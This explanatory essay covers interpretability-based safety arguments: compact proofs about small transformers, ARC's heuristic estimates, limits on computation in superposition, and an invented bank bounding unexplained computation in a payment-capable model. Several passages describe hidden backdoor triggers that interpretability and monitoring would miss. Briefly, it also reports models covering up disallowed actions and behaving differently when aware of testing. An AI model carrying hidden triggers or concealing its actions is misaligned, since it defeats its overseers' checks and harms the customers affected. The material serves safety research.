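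The proofs become more useful as the input gets longer. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, and the cubic proof guaranteed 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% accuracy. For 20 numbers there are about 10³⁶ possible inputs. A brute-force proof would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, whereas the cubic proof took less than two minutes.

Random sampling would still give a better bound on average accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 random inputs would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the four-number network is at least about 98.7% accurate. The proof adds certainty about particular inputs. It counts the inputs on which the network must be right, so an attacker limited to those inputs can't cause a mistake. This guarantee assumes that the network's arithmetic is exact, and Gross and colleagues leave the effect of rounding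 to future work.

### How small errors compound

The most instructive failure concerns the attention scores. The network's weights determine a 64 × 64 table of scores, one for each combination of a last number and a number to attend to. Any such table is a sum of patterns, each formed by multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers. A pattern's strength is called its singular value. In these networks, the strongest pattern has a singular value of about 7,800 and the next one about 13, so the table is almost rank one, meaning that a single pattern accounts for nearly all of it. In that pattern, larger numbers get higher scores almost regardless of which number comes last.

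The network doesn't store this table. It stores four smaller matrices whose product is the table:

scores = (embedding of the last number) · Q · Kᵀ · (embedding of the attended numbers)ᵀ

Multiplying the four factors into a single table is easy for a vocabulary of 64, but for the vocabulary of Llama-3-8B the table would have some 16 billion entries. A proof for a larger model therefore has to work with the factors separately. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest one or two patterns from each factor and calculated their effect exactly. The remainder of each factor looked like noise, and the product of the four remainders is the error they had to bound.

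Only differences within a row of the error table matter, because adding the same amount to all scores leaves attention unchanged. In the copy they examined most closely, the largest such difference was 1.85. Before a fixed rescaling, the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so this error is worth about a quarter of a step. Most methods of bounding it gave much larger values:

| Method | Limit on the error | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
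|---|---|---|
| Multiplying out all four leftovers | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
| Row differences, after some multiplication | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Product of the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Row differences, factor by factor | 97 | 14 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and it is very quick to compute. No matrix can stretch a vector by more than its largest singular value, so the product of the largest singular values is an upper bound on how much a product of matrices can stretch a vector. The bound is exact only if each matrix maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next matrix stretches most. Noise rarely lines up this way, but a proof that bounds each factor separately can't rule it out.

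With an error of up to 14 steps, the proof can only guarantee that the largest number gets the most attention when every smaller number is at least about 15 below it. This is true of 37% of inputs. Proofs with this limit guarantee an accuracy of 28 to 32% on average, depending on how they treat the direct path.

Bounding the factors separately guarantees an accuracy of 28 to 32%. A network that always answered 63 would be right only 6% of the time, so Gross and colleagues are too harsh in calling this result trivial. But some of their other bounds are vacuous. When they used only singular values to limit the error in the direct path, the proof covered about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

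Gross and colleagues call the underlying problem compounding structureless errors. The leftovers have no recognised pattern that a short proof could use to show that their worst cases don't coincide. Here, four factors are enough to turn an error of 1.85 into a limit of 43 or 97. A deep network has many more steps, and the error recursion from the second section enlarges the limit at each step where the amplification exceeds 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, even when measurements show that they don't.

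### Later proofs and larger networks

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to an MLP, which is harder to compress because of its nonlinear function. Their one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 59, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of its MLP but had checked the step between them only by trying all the inputs.

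Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates the area under a wave-shaped curve. Each of its 512 neurons contributes a rectangle whose height matches the curve at one point φ. Since the slope of the curve is never more than 2, the rectangle's height differs from the curve at any other point x by at most 2·|x − φ|. Adding up these limits over all rectangles gives a bound on the total error that holds for every input, and the computation required is proportional to the number of neurons.

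The network uses waves of four frequencies. The true error was 3 to 5% of the correct area, while the proved bound was 48 to 70%. A vacuous bound would be 100%. The proved bound is loose because the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. These errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues know of no efficient way to calculate by how much. They repeated the analysis on 150 more copies of the network and again obtained non-vacuous bounds wherever the neurons followed the pattern.

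The original explanation left out a small part of the network that turned out to be important for the hardest cases. For most neurons, a wave of one frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in the input. The signal from these main waves almost disappears for certain pairs of numbers, which should make the right answer hard to find. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly to a wave of twice their main frequency. This response is part of the last few percent of the variance, and it favours the right answer for just those pairs.

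Compact proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations. For the networks in the first section that were trained on group operations, the third team's more detailed explanation led to a tighter bound for the same length of proof, according to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026). Comparing bounds in this way is more objective than judging how plausible each explanation sounds.

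Another approach is to change the network to fit the explanation better. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation. Judging by its title, the paper treats this as a step towards scaling compact proofs. Such training could shrink the remainder directly, but the resulting proof would hold for the fine-tuned network, not the original.

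The early proofs also required people to work out a new argument for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to construct the proof automatically from a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but uses a single list of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The proof follows the recursion from the second section, where the new error at each layer comes from replacing the layer with a description in terms of features.

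Part of this new error comes from coupling between features. A neuron in an MLP usually receives input from several active features at once, and because the neuron is nonlinear, one can't simply add up their separate effects. The proof treats the feature with the largest contribution as if it acted alone and limits how much the others could change the result. For feature j at neuron k, this limit is proportional to

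(size of neuron k's output weights) × |contribution of feature j to neuron k's input|

If one feature dominates each neuron, the interaction terms are small, like the entries outside the blocks in Simon's matrix. In an ordinary crosscoder, however, the largest feature accounts for only 30% of the contributions to a typical neuron. Penalizing the interaction terms during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to 92% with about 25% higher reconstruction loss.

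The penalty makes the model's computation simpler to describe. In one test, the experimenters kept only the largest feature at each neuron in a middle layer. With a moderate penalty, the model retained 63% of the performance it had with the complete reconstruction, compared with 10% without the penalty. But a strong penalty halved the performance of the complete reconstruction in that layer.

The experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bounds were non-vacuous for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. The crosscoder removes the need to write each proof by hand, but it doesn't stop errors from compounding across layers. So far, compact proofs have given useful bounds for whole networks only when those networks had a single layer and a simple mathematical task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that extending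 them to much larger models, where superposition adds noise, is an open problem.

### Estimates that presume independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on the four-number network, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to bound every possible interaction between parts, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. It is also hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, the digits of π look random, so we expect a tenth of them to be zeros, but that is not a proof.

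ARC proposes to presume that there is no structure until someone points it out. An argument of this kind is called a heuristic argument, and ARC calls its result a heuristic explanation. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, 2022) discusses how to make the idea precise. In the simplest case, one estimates the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y, unless X and Y have a known connection. Researchers who study circuits already reason like this. When they find a neuron that detects curves, they assume that no other neuron cancels its effect until someone finds one that does.

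Presuming that errors are independent greatly reduces the estimate of how much they accumulate. Suppose each of 32 layers adds an error of 1% of the activation's size, and later layers pass it on unchanged. If all the errors point in the same direction, the total is 32%. If they are independent and zero on average, their squares add, and the typical total is √32 × 1%, or about 5.7%. If each error were +1% or −1% with equal probability, all 32 would have the same sign about once in two billion cases. An average-case estimate can ignore that possibility, but a worst-case proof has to allow for it.

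Amplification still increases the total error when errors are independent. With an amplification of 1.1, the typical total for independent errors after 32 layers is 46%, compared with the worst case of about 200% from the second section. An estimate that assumes independence is therefore most useful when amplification is close to or below 1.

ARC has produced an average-case estimate for the four-number network. The estimate roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of assuming their worst values. The estimated accuracy is much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds from the proofs are. This is encouraging, although the network is a favourable case because researchers already understood it well.

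A heuristic argument can change when someone finds more structure. ARC illustrates this with a logical circuit that has eight inputs, each true or false, and two halves joined by an OR gate, which outputs "true" if at least one half does. Someone who knows only this would presume that the halves are independent and that each is true half of the time, and so estimate that the circuit outputs "true" on 75% of inputs.

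The arrangement of the NOT gates suggests that the halves tend to disagree, with a correlation of −0.125, which raises the estimate to 78.1%. On closer inspection, every AND gate in one half has an OR gate as its counterpart in the other, so the two halves are exact opposites. One of them is therefore always true, and the estimate rises to 100%. This last argument happens to be a proof, but the earlier estimates were reasonable given what was known at the time.

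ARC uses "surprise", measured in bits, to quantify how much remains unexplained. The total is the surprise of the explanation itself, such as the number of coincidences it includes, plus the surprise of the observed behaviour given the explanation. The circuit outputs "true" on all 256 inputs. With no explanation, this is like 256 coin flips all landing heads, so the total is 256 bits. Knowing about the final OR gate reduces the total to about 107 bits, and the complete explanation reduces it to 23. A large total can indicate more structure to find.

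Estimates could be especially useful for rare behaviour, which takes many trials to measure by sampling. Suppose a network takes a forbidden action only if three internal conditions are met at once, and each is met on 1% of inputs. A few thousand inputs are enough to measure each condition roughly. If the conditions are independent, the action occurs on one input in a million. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low by sampling would take about three million trials. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true rate is 1%, which is 10,000 times the estimate.

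### Correlations that training creates

Presuming independence in a trained network is risky, because training adjusts all the weights together. There is some evidence of this in the four-number network, where Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four leftover matrices with random numbers of similar sizes and recalculated the error. The largest difference within a row was typically 1.31 (standard deviation about 0.13), compared with 1.85 in the trained network. The leftover matrices looked like noise, but their product was larger than independent noise would produce.

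Gross and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training data. The errors tend to be larger for larger numbers. When the largest number in an input is high, the next largest is more likely to be well below it, so errors there do less harm. Training mainly reduces errors that affect performance on the training data. The consequences are mild in this network. The presumption of independence underestimates the error by about 30%, while the factor-by-factor proof overestimates it more than fiftyfold.

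For a safety argument, an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake. Even weak correlations can matter when there are many errors. If n errors of 1% each have the same correlation ρ with one another, the typical total is

1% × √(n·(1 + (n − 1)·ρ))

With 32 errors and a correlation of 0.1, this gives 11.5%, twice the estimate for independent errors. A correlation of 0.5 gives 23%. Correlations can also make the total smaller. For example, treating the cancelling pairs of neurons in the section on ablation as independent would give too high an estimate.

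One could measure the correlations between the errors of 32 layers, since there are only 496 pairs. The 30 million features in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku form about 450 trillion pairs, too many to check. The measurements would also describe only ordinary inputs, and errors that are nearly independent on those inputs could still align on an unusual prompt.

ARC does not claim that the presumption is always correct. It says that estimates should change as people find structure, and that a sufficiently thorough search should lead to a reliable conclusion. It wants to automate the search with the same kind of optimisation that trains networks. The search would run alongside training, so that the explanation could account for how training shaped the network, including any backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a network and that appear only in response to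 a trigger.

This is a reasonable research programme, but it doesn't yet provide the bound B that a safety argument needs. An estimate doesn't include the probability that important structure is still missing from it. Behaviour that contradicts the estimate can reveal missing structure, as when the logical circuit kept producing "true". But if a network would respond dangerously to a phrase that nobody has tried, no observed behaviour contradicts the estimate.

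ARC also accepts that some computations are best treated as random, even after a thorough search. Its example is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. Suppose a network takes a forbidden action only when a 40-bit hash of its input equals a stored value. The estimated probability of the action would be about one in a trillion, which is correct for random inputs, but someone who knows a matching input could cause the action every time. A worst-case proof would overstate the risk, because every input would have to be treated as a possible trigger unless the hash was calculated for all of them.

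## Using the bound in a safety argument

A bound on the remainder helps a safety argument only if the behavior predicted by the description avoids the harm by a margin larger than the bound. The argument must also connect the quantities researchers can bound, such as scores and probabilities, to the harm people want to prevent.

### From the bound to a decision

Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer customers' messages, and the model can start payments. The bank wants to show that the model won't start a payment the customer did not request. (The bank and all its numbers are invented.) Its argument has five steps:

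1. State the harm and the setting, here an unrequested payment in reply to a single written message.
2. Name the parts of the network that decide about payments, and check that each behaves as described.
3. Bound the effect of the couplings that the description ignores. Call this limit C.
4. Bound the effect of the undescribed computation. Call this limit U.
5. Argue from the model's choice of action to the harm itself.

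C and U have to be in the same units as the decision. Suppose the model gives every action a score and takes the action with the highest. On a message x, the description's decision margin is

m(x) = score of the best permitted action − score of the unrequested payment

C and U limit how much the two kinds of remainder can change such a difference. This gives the margin rule that if m(x) > C + U, the network does not start the payment either. As in the previous section's proofs, every other message counts as a possible failure.

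Adding C and U is valid only if the bank measures U in the complete network and C in what is left after removing the undescribed computation. Removing that computation changes the difference in scores by at most U, and then removing the ignored couplings changes it by at most C. If the bank measured both in the complete network, undescribed computation could compensate for a missing coupling, and C would be too small.

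Suppose C is 0.4 points, and each of the model's 32 layers leaves out computation worth at most 0.05 points. By the error recursion in the second section, U then depends on how much later layers amplify these errors. The bank runs the description on 100,000 messages and finds margins between 2.5 and 10 points:

| Amplification per layer | U | C + U | Possible failures in 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
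| 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 400 |
| 1.1 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 100,000 |

If the bank tolerates one failure in 10,000 messages, the result in the first row is usable. By the rule of three, the bank can be 95% confident that at most 3 in 100,000 messages have a margin of 2 points or less. The result in the last row is vacuous because the bank has to count every message as a possible failure, as it would have without examining the network.

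The middle row is forty times the tolerance, but the bank can still use it. The bank can run the description on each incoming message and pass those with a margin of 4.2 points or less, about one in 250, to an employee. If C and U hold for every possible message, this also works against attackers, because each of their messages either has a margin above 4.2 points or goes to an employee.

The rule assumes the model always takes the highest-scoring action. Chatbots usually choose at random instead, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The probability of the payment is then at most 1/(1 + e^(m − C − U)). Even with a margin of 10 points and a C + U of 2, this limit is 0.03%, three times what the bank tolerates. The bank would have to turn off random choice for payments.

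A bound on the remainder's average effect is much less useful. If the average effect is 0.5 points, then by Markov's inequality the effect exceeds t points on at most 0.5/t of messages. For that limit to be one in 10,000, t would have to be 5,000 points, far more than any margin in the example.

The margin rule works even if nobody understands the description, since the bank only has to run it. But if the bank wants to claim that margins are large on messages unlike its sample, it needs to know why the named parts give the payment a low score. Wrong names for features would undermine that claim.

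The last step, from action to harm, can also fail when the harm doesn't come from a single, recognisable action, the way it does with an unrequested payment. For example, a model could gradually talk a customer into a bad investment while taking only permitted actions, and no score in any one reply would correspond to the harm. It is unclear what C and U should limit in such cases.

### How much can a small remainder compute?

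A team whose SAE leaves 1% of the variance unexplained might argue that the 1% has no room for anything dangerous. But a single harmful rule takes hardly any room. If two features x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, one neuron can compute their logical AND:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The neuron outputs 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Suppose x₁ marks messages about invoices and x₂ marks an unusual phrase. If the neuron's output adds 20 points to the payment score, anyone who uses the phrase in a message about an invoice can trigger a payment. This rule needs only one neuron, and Llama-3-8B has more than 450,000 MLP neurons.

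Theoretical work on computation in superposition studies how many rules of this kind a given number of neurons can compute. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Kaarel Hänni and colleagues construct a layer that computes the AND of every pair among m features. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it becomes active when at least two features in its subset are present. To estimate the AND of one pair, they average all the neurons connected to both features. Other features also activate some of these neurons, but the average stays close to the right answer if few features are present at a time. For a fixed error tolerance, about √m neurons are enough for all m(m − 1)/2 pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the inputs are in superposition.

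*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves limits in the other direction by counting. A network whose weights take up P bits has at most 2ᴾ settings, so it can perform at most 2ᴾ different tasks. There are 1,000! ways to reorder 1,000 features, so a network that could be trained to produce any of these orders needs at least log₂(1,000!) bits, or about 8,530. In general, m′ output features need on the order of m′·log m′ bits. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so it can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although it could store exponentially many.

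If the remainder occupied 100 of a layer's 10,000 neurons, this formula would give it a capacity of about 1,500 features, compared with 7.5 million for the whole layer (taking the unknown constant factor as 1 and logarithms to base 2). The capacity shrinks much faster than the number of neurons, but 1,500 features is still far more than a harmful behaviour needs.

The 1% of variance that an SAE leaves out also differs from 1% of the neurons. Variance measures signal strength. A signal with 1% of the variance has about a tenth of the usual amplitude, but it can extend over every dimension of the layer, and a later layer can restore its strength by multiplying it by ten. The limit Adler and Shavit prove depends on neurons and bits, so a low FVU does not reduce it.

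The n²/log n limit applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in a large family, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. It does not cap what one particular network computes. A single specialised function, such as computing all pairwise ANDs in a fixed order, can need far fewer neurons. This is why the construction by Hänni and colleagues can use fewer neurons than the limit seems to allow.

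Both results assume features that are either present or absent, with only a few present at once. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that binary features don't fully capture the continuous values in modern models, and that the resources their construction needs grow exponentially with the number of features present at once. Their sharpest limits also require the outputs to be in a set order. The ignored logarithmic factors can be enormous. One version of the all-pairs construction needs a number of neurons proportional to the eighth power of log m, which Shi and colleagues calculate is about 25 billion for a million features.

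The constructions also don't establish what training produces. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about a toy network that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features using 50 neurons. At first it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Later experiments traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs, and without the mixing the network computed half the features and ignored the rest. When the training loss penalised large errors more heavily, the network shared its neurons, with five to seven neurons used for each feature and each neuron used for 10 to 12 features. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a network trained on the all-pairs task did not approach the theoretical limits, because the experimenters restricted its neurons but gave it plenty of parameters.

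On this evidence, a small remainder could contain harmful computation, and nobody can tell from its size whether it does. The bank therefore has to bound the remainder's effect on the payment score directly.

### Leftover noise and leftover learning

Some of the remainder may be noise that training never removed, and there is no particular reason to expect noise to favour a forbidden action. But training can also shape part of the remainder into a hidden rule that produces a forbidden action under specific conditions. An average-case estimate might therefore be adequate for noise but not for such a rule.

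Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, try to tell the two apart in a one-layer transformer, where the noise consists of the interference weights described in the second section. They give each connection two scores. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the outputs, and helpfulness is a signed score that separates connections that improve performance from those that harm it. In an earlier toy model, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit the model was trained to implement.

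A safety argument that uses this method could miss a hidden rule that responds to a rare phrase. Such a rule has no effect on the loss in ordinary text, so it would look like an irrelevant connection. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connected were never active together. Turner and colleagues had suggested that these were interference weights, and most of them probably are. But a connection from a trigger phrase to a forbidden action would show the same pattern if the phrase didn't occur in those tokens.

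A researcher could also make the opposite mistake and infer a rule that the network never learned. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND, so "invoice and unusual phrase" could be readable from the remainder even without such a rule. Only an intervention would show whether the network uses the combination.

Even pure noise can be dangerous when someone else chooses the input. Shi and colleagues review the evidence on the hypothesis, mentioned in the second section, that many small interfering connections cause adversarial examples. In a toy model from 2022, vulnerability to small perturbations more than tripled as superposition formed. In a later experiment with a narrow layer, the best attacks found by a search closely matched the directions predicted from the interference between classes, with a cosine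 similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the interference disappeared and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Shi and colleagues consider the mechanism plausible in these controlled cases and its importance in ordinary deep networks unresolved. For a model that anyone can write to, the bank should not use a smaller U just because the leftovers look random.

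### Residual doubts and freedom from interference

Safety engineers in other fields also have to argue from incomplete evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out one of their methods. The argument should be deductive wherever possible, so that the conclusion follows if the evidence is right. The case also records reasons for doubting it, called defeaters, and the response to each. "The remainder contains a hidden trigger" would be a defeater of the bank's case, and the bank could answer it only with a U that covers every message.

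Some doubts remain after the engineers have dealt with the defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists three kinds that Bloomfield and Rushby identified and adds a fourth, contextual doubt. Each has an equivalent in the bank's argument:

| Kind of doubt | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | The logic of the argument | The bank adds C and U but measured both in the complete network |
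| Evidential | The quality of the evidence | The bank measured amplification with random noise, which may understate it |
| Interior | A valid step that is unsound in this use | The margin rule assumes the highest score wins, but the software chooses at random |
| Contextual | Outside conditions | Fraudsters start writing messages designed to cause payments |

A smaller U would not settle any of these doubts. *Assurance 2.0* accordingly considers the positive case, the negative case and the residual doubts separately, as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains, and does not reduce confidence to one number.

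ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, has a concept that is closer to coupling. It requires freedom from interference between elements of different criticality. *A question about ISO26262* (Haworth, 2017) quotes a definition of this, which is that no failure of one element causes another to fail in a way that could violate a safety requirement. For example, the entertainment system may exchange data with the brakes, but the brakes must still work if it crashes. The standard allows coupling that cannot lead to the harm, much as the margin rule does.

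TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021) lists the three types of interference in the standard: timing and execution, memory, and exchange of information. Engineers design hardware and software to prevent them. Texas Instruments makes car chips with a safety section that has its own voltage, clock and reset, and can keep working if the rest of the chip crashes. Firewalls restrict which incoming requests get through. AUTOSAR, a set of standards for car software, includes memory partitioning and timing monitoring.

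Timing is hardly a problem inside a transformer, because every layer runs once per pass in a fixed order. The comparison fails for memory, because all modules write to the same residual stream and nothing prevents one from writing in a direction that another reads. The stream also doesn't record which module wrote what, so a module cannot reject input from an untrusted source. A firewall works because its designers know which requests are legitimate, but no such specification exists for a trained network, and blocking a direction could remove something the network needs.

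The closest equivalent to a wall inside a network is a weight of exactly zero, which rules out a direct connection on every input. Most weights in the weight-sparse transformers from the section on testing are zero, but influence can still pass through the remaining weights and through intermediate modules. Isolation works much better around the network than inside it. The bank can put the payment system behind a separate program that checks for the customer's request and enforces this rule whatever the remainder contains.

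### What partial understanding can support

Partial understanding of a network is often enough to show that a problem exists. If researchers find an internal feature that represents deceiving the user and show that it drives the model's answers, not understanding the rest of the network doesn't weaken the finding much. But to show that no deception occurs, they have to explain the whole network or bound the effect of the part they haven't explained.

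In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) argues that researchers are unlikely to reach that standard because of superposition, the errors of current tools and the difficulty of proving a negative. Nanda leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind and once believed that it was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" roughly means a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that either interpretability or behavioural tests can provide this for systems much smarter than people. Nanda is explicitly uncertain, however, about what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

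Nanda thinks interpretability is still worth using as one of several imperfect safety checks, because it may fail in different cases from the others. As an invented example, suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and a check of the models' internals misses half. If the misses are independent, only 5% of dangerous models pass both. If the internal check misses every model that the tests miss, 10% still pass. The value of a check therefore depends on how much its failures overlap with those of the others. To address the same problem in cars, Part 9 of ISO 26262 calls for an analysis of dependent failures (ISO, 2018).

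Others hold that near-complete understanding could give much stronger assurance. A commenter on Nanda's essay proposed that someone who understands 99.9% of a model could run a replacement built from that understanding, leaving out the 0.1% that might contain a deception circuit. This would remove the remainder instead of bounding it, but replacements made with the methods in earlier sections lose a great deal of ability, as when a transcoder replaced every MLP at once.

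Another reply doubted that leaving out the 0.1% would be safe, because the exact strengths of features could carry information missing from their names, and many rules that make sense individually could combine into something unexpected. This is a strong objection to relying on names, but a weaker one to a proof about the replacement's outputs, since a proof does not depend on what the features are called. Such proofs exist only for very small networks, as the previous section explained.

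Developers have moved towards the more modest goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it) in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example.

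A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand networks completely, but now concentrates on monitoring models' internal activity and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, work that can proceed without a complete description. Lindsey explains that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

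Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of a developer's safety argument. Its case about misaligned models in high-stakes settings consists of eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. None of the eight claims is a bound on unexplained computation. The report's limitations include the hidden-trigger problem, described as the possibility that context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

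The overall judgement can change when new evidence arrives. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. A case built on several kinds of evidence can be corrected in this way without failing, but the bank's deductive argument would fail if someone found even one message on which the remainder moved the payment score by more than C + U.

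Anthropic also used internal evidence to assess Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the awareness to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached this level, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This is useful information that the text alone might not have revealed, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. An argument based on margins would need that estimate, because a feature can influence many decisions slightly or reverse a few.

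### Changes that void the measurements

C, U and the margins apply to one set of weights, one description and one way of using the model. The bank has to reconsider them after any of these changes:

| Change | What no longer holds |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or any other update of the weights | C, U and the margins |
| A new SAE or a different choice of modules | C, U and the margins, since they refer to the old description |
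| Rounding the weights to fewer bits to save memory | All three, unless someone bounds the effect of rounding |
| Random choice of actions | The step from margin to decision |
| A new tool, such as one for changing account details | The list of forbidden actions |
| Attachments, long conversations or new languages | The sample of margins, and C and U if they also come from a sample |
| Opening the system to the public | Every figure that assumes ordinary messages |

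A small change to the model doesn't always require a new analysis. If the developer can prove that rounding the weights changes the difference in scores by at most E, the bank can treat the rounding as part of the remainder and require m(x) > C + U + E. In the usable example, the smallest margin was 2.5 points and C + U was 2.0, so every message in the sample would still meet the requirement if E were less than 0.5.

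Training a model to do well on the measurements is riskier. If a developer penalises a named feature for unrequested payments, training may remove the behaviour or move the computation into a part of the network that the description doesn't cover. The margins would improve in both cases, so the developer would have to measure U again, preferably with an SAE trained on the new network.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* mentions monitoring during operation as one way to manage doubt about changes in the outside world. The bank could record the margin of every message and investigate if more than 3 in 100,000 fell to 2 points or below. That would reveal a change in what customers write, but not an attack through the remainder. The margin comes from the description, so a hidden rule could trigger a payment while the recorded margin stayed high.
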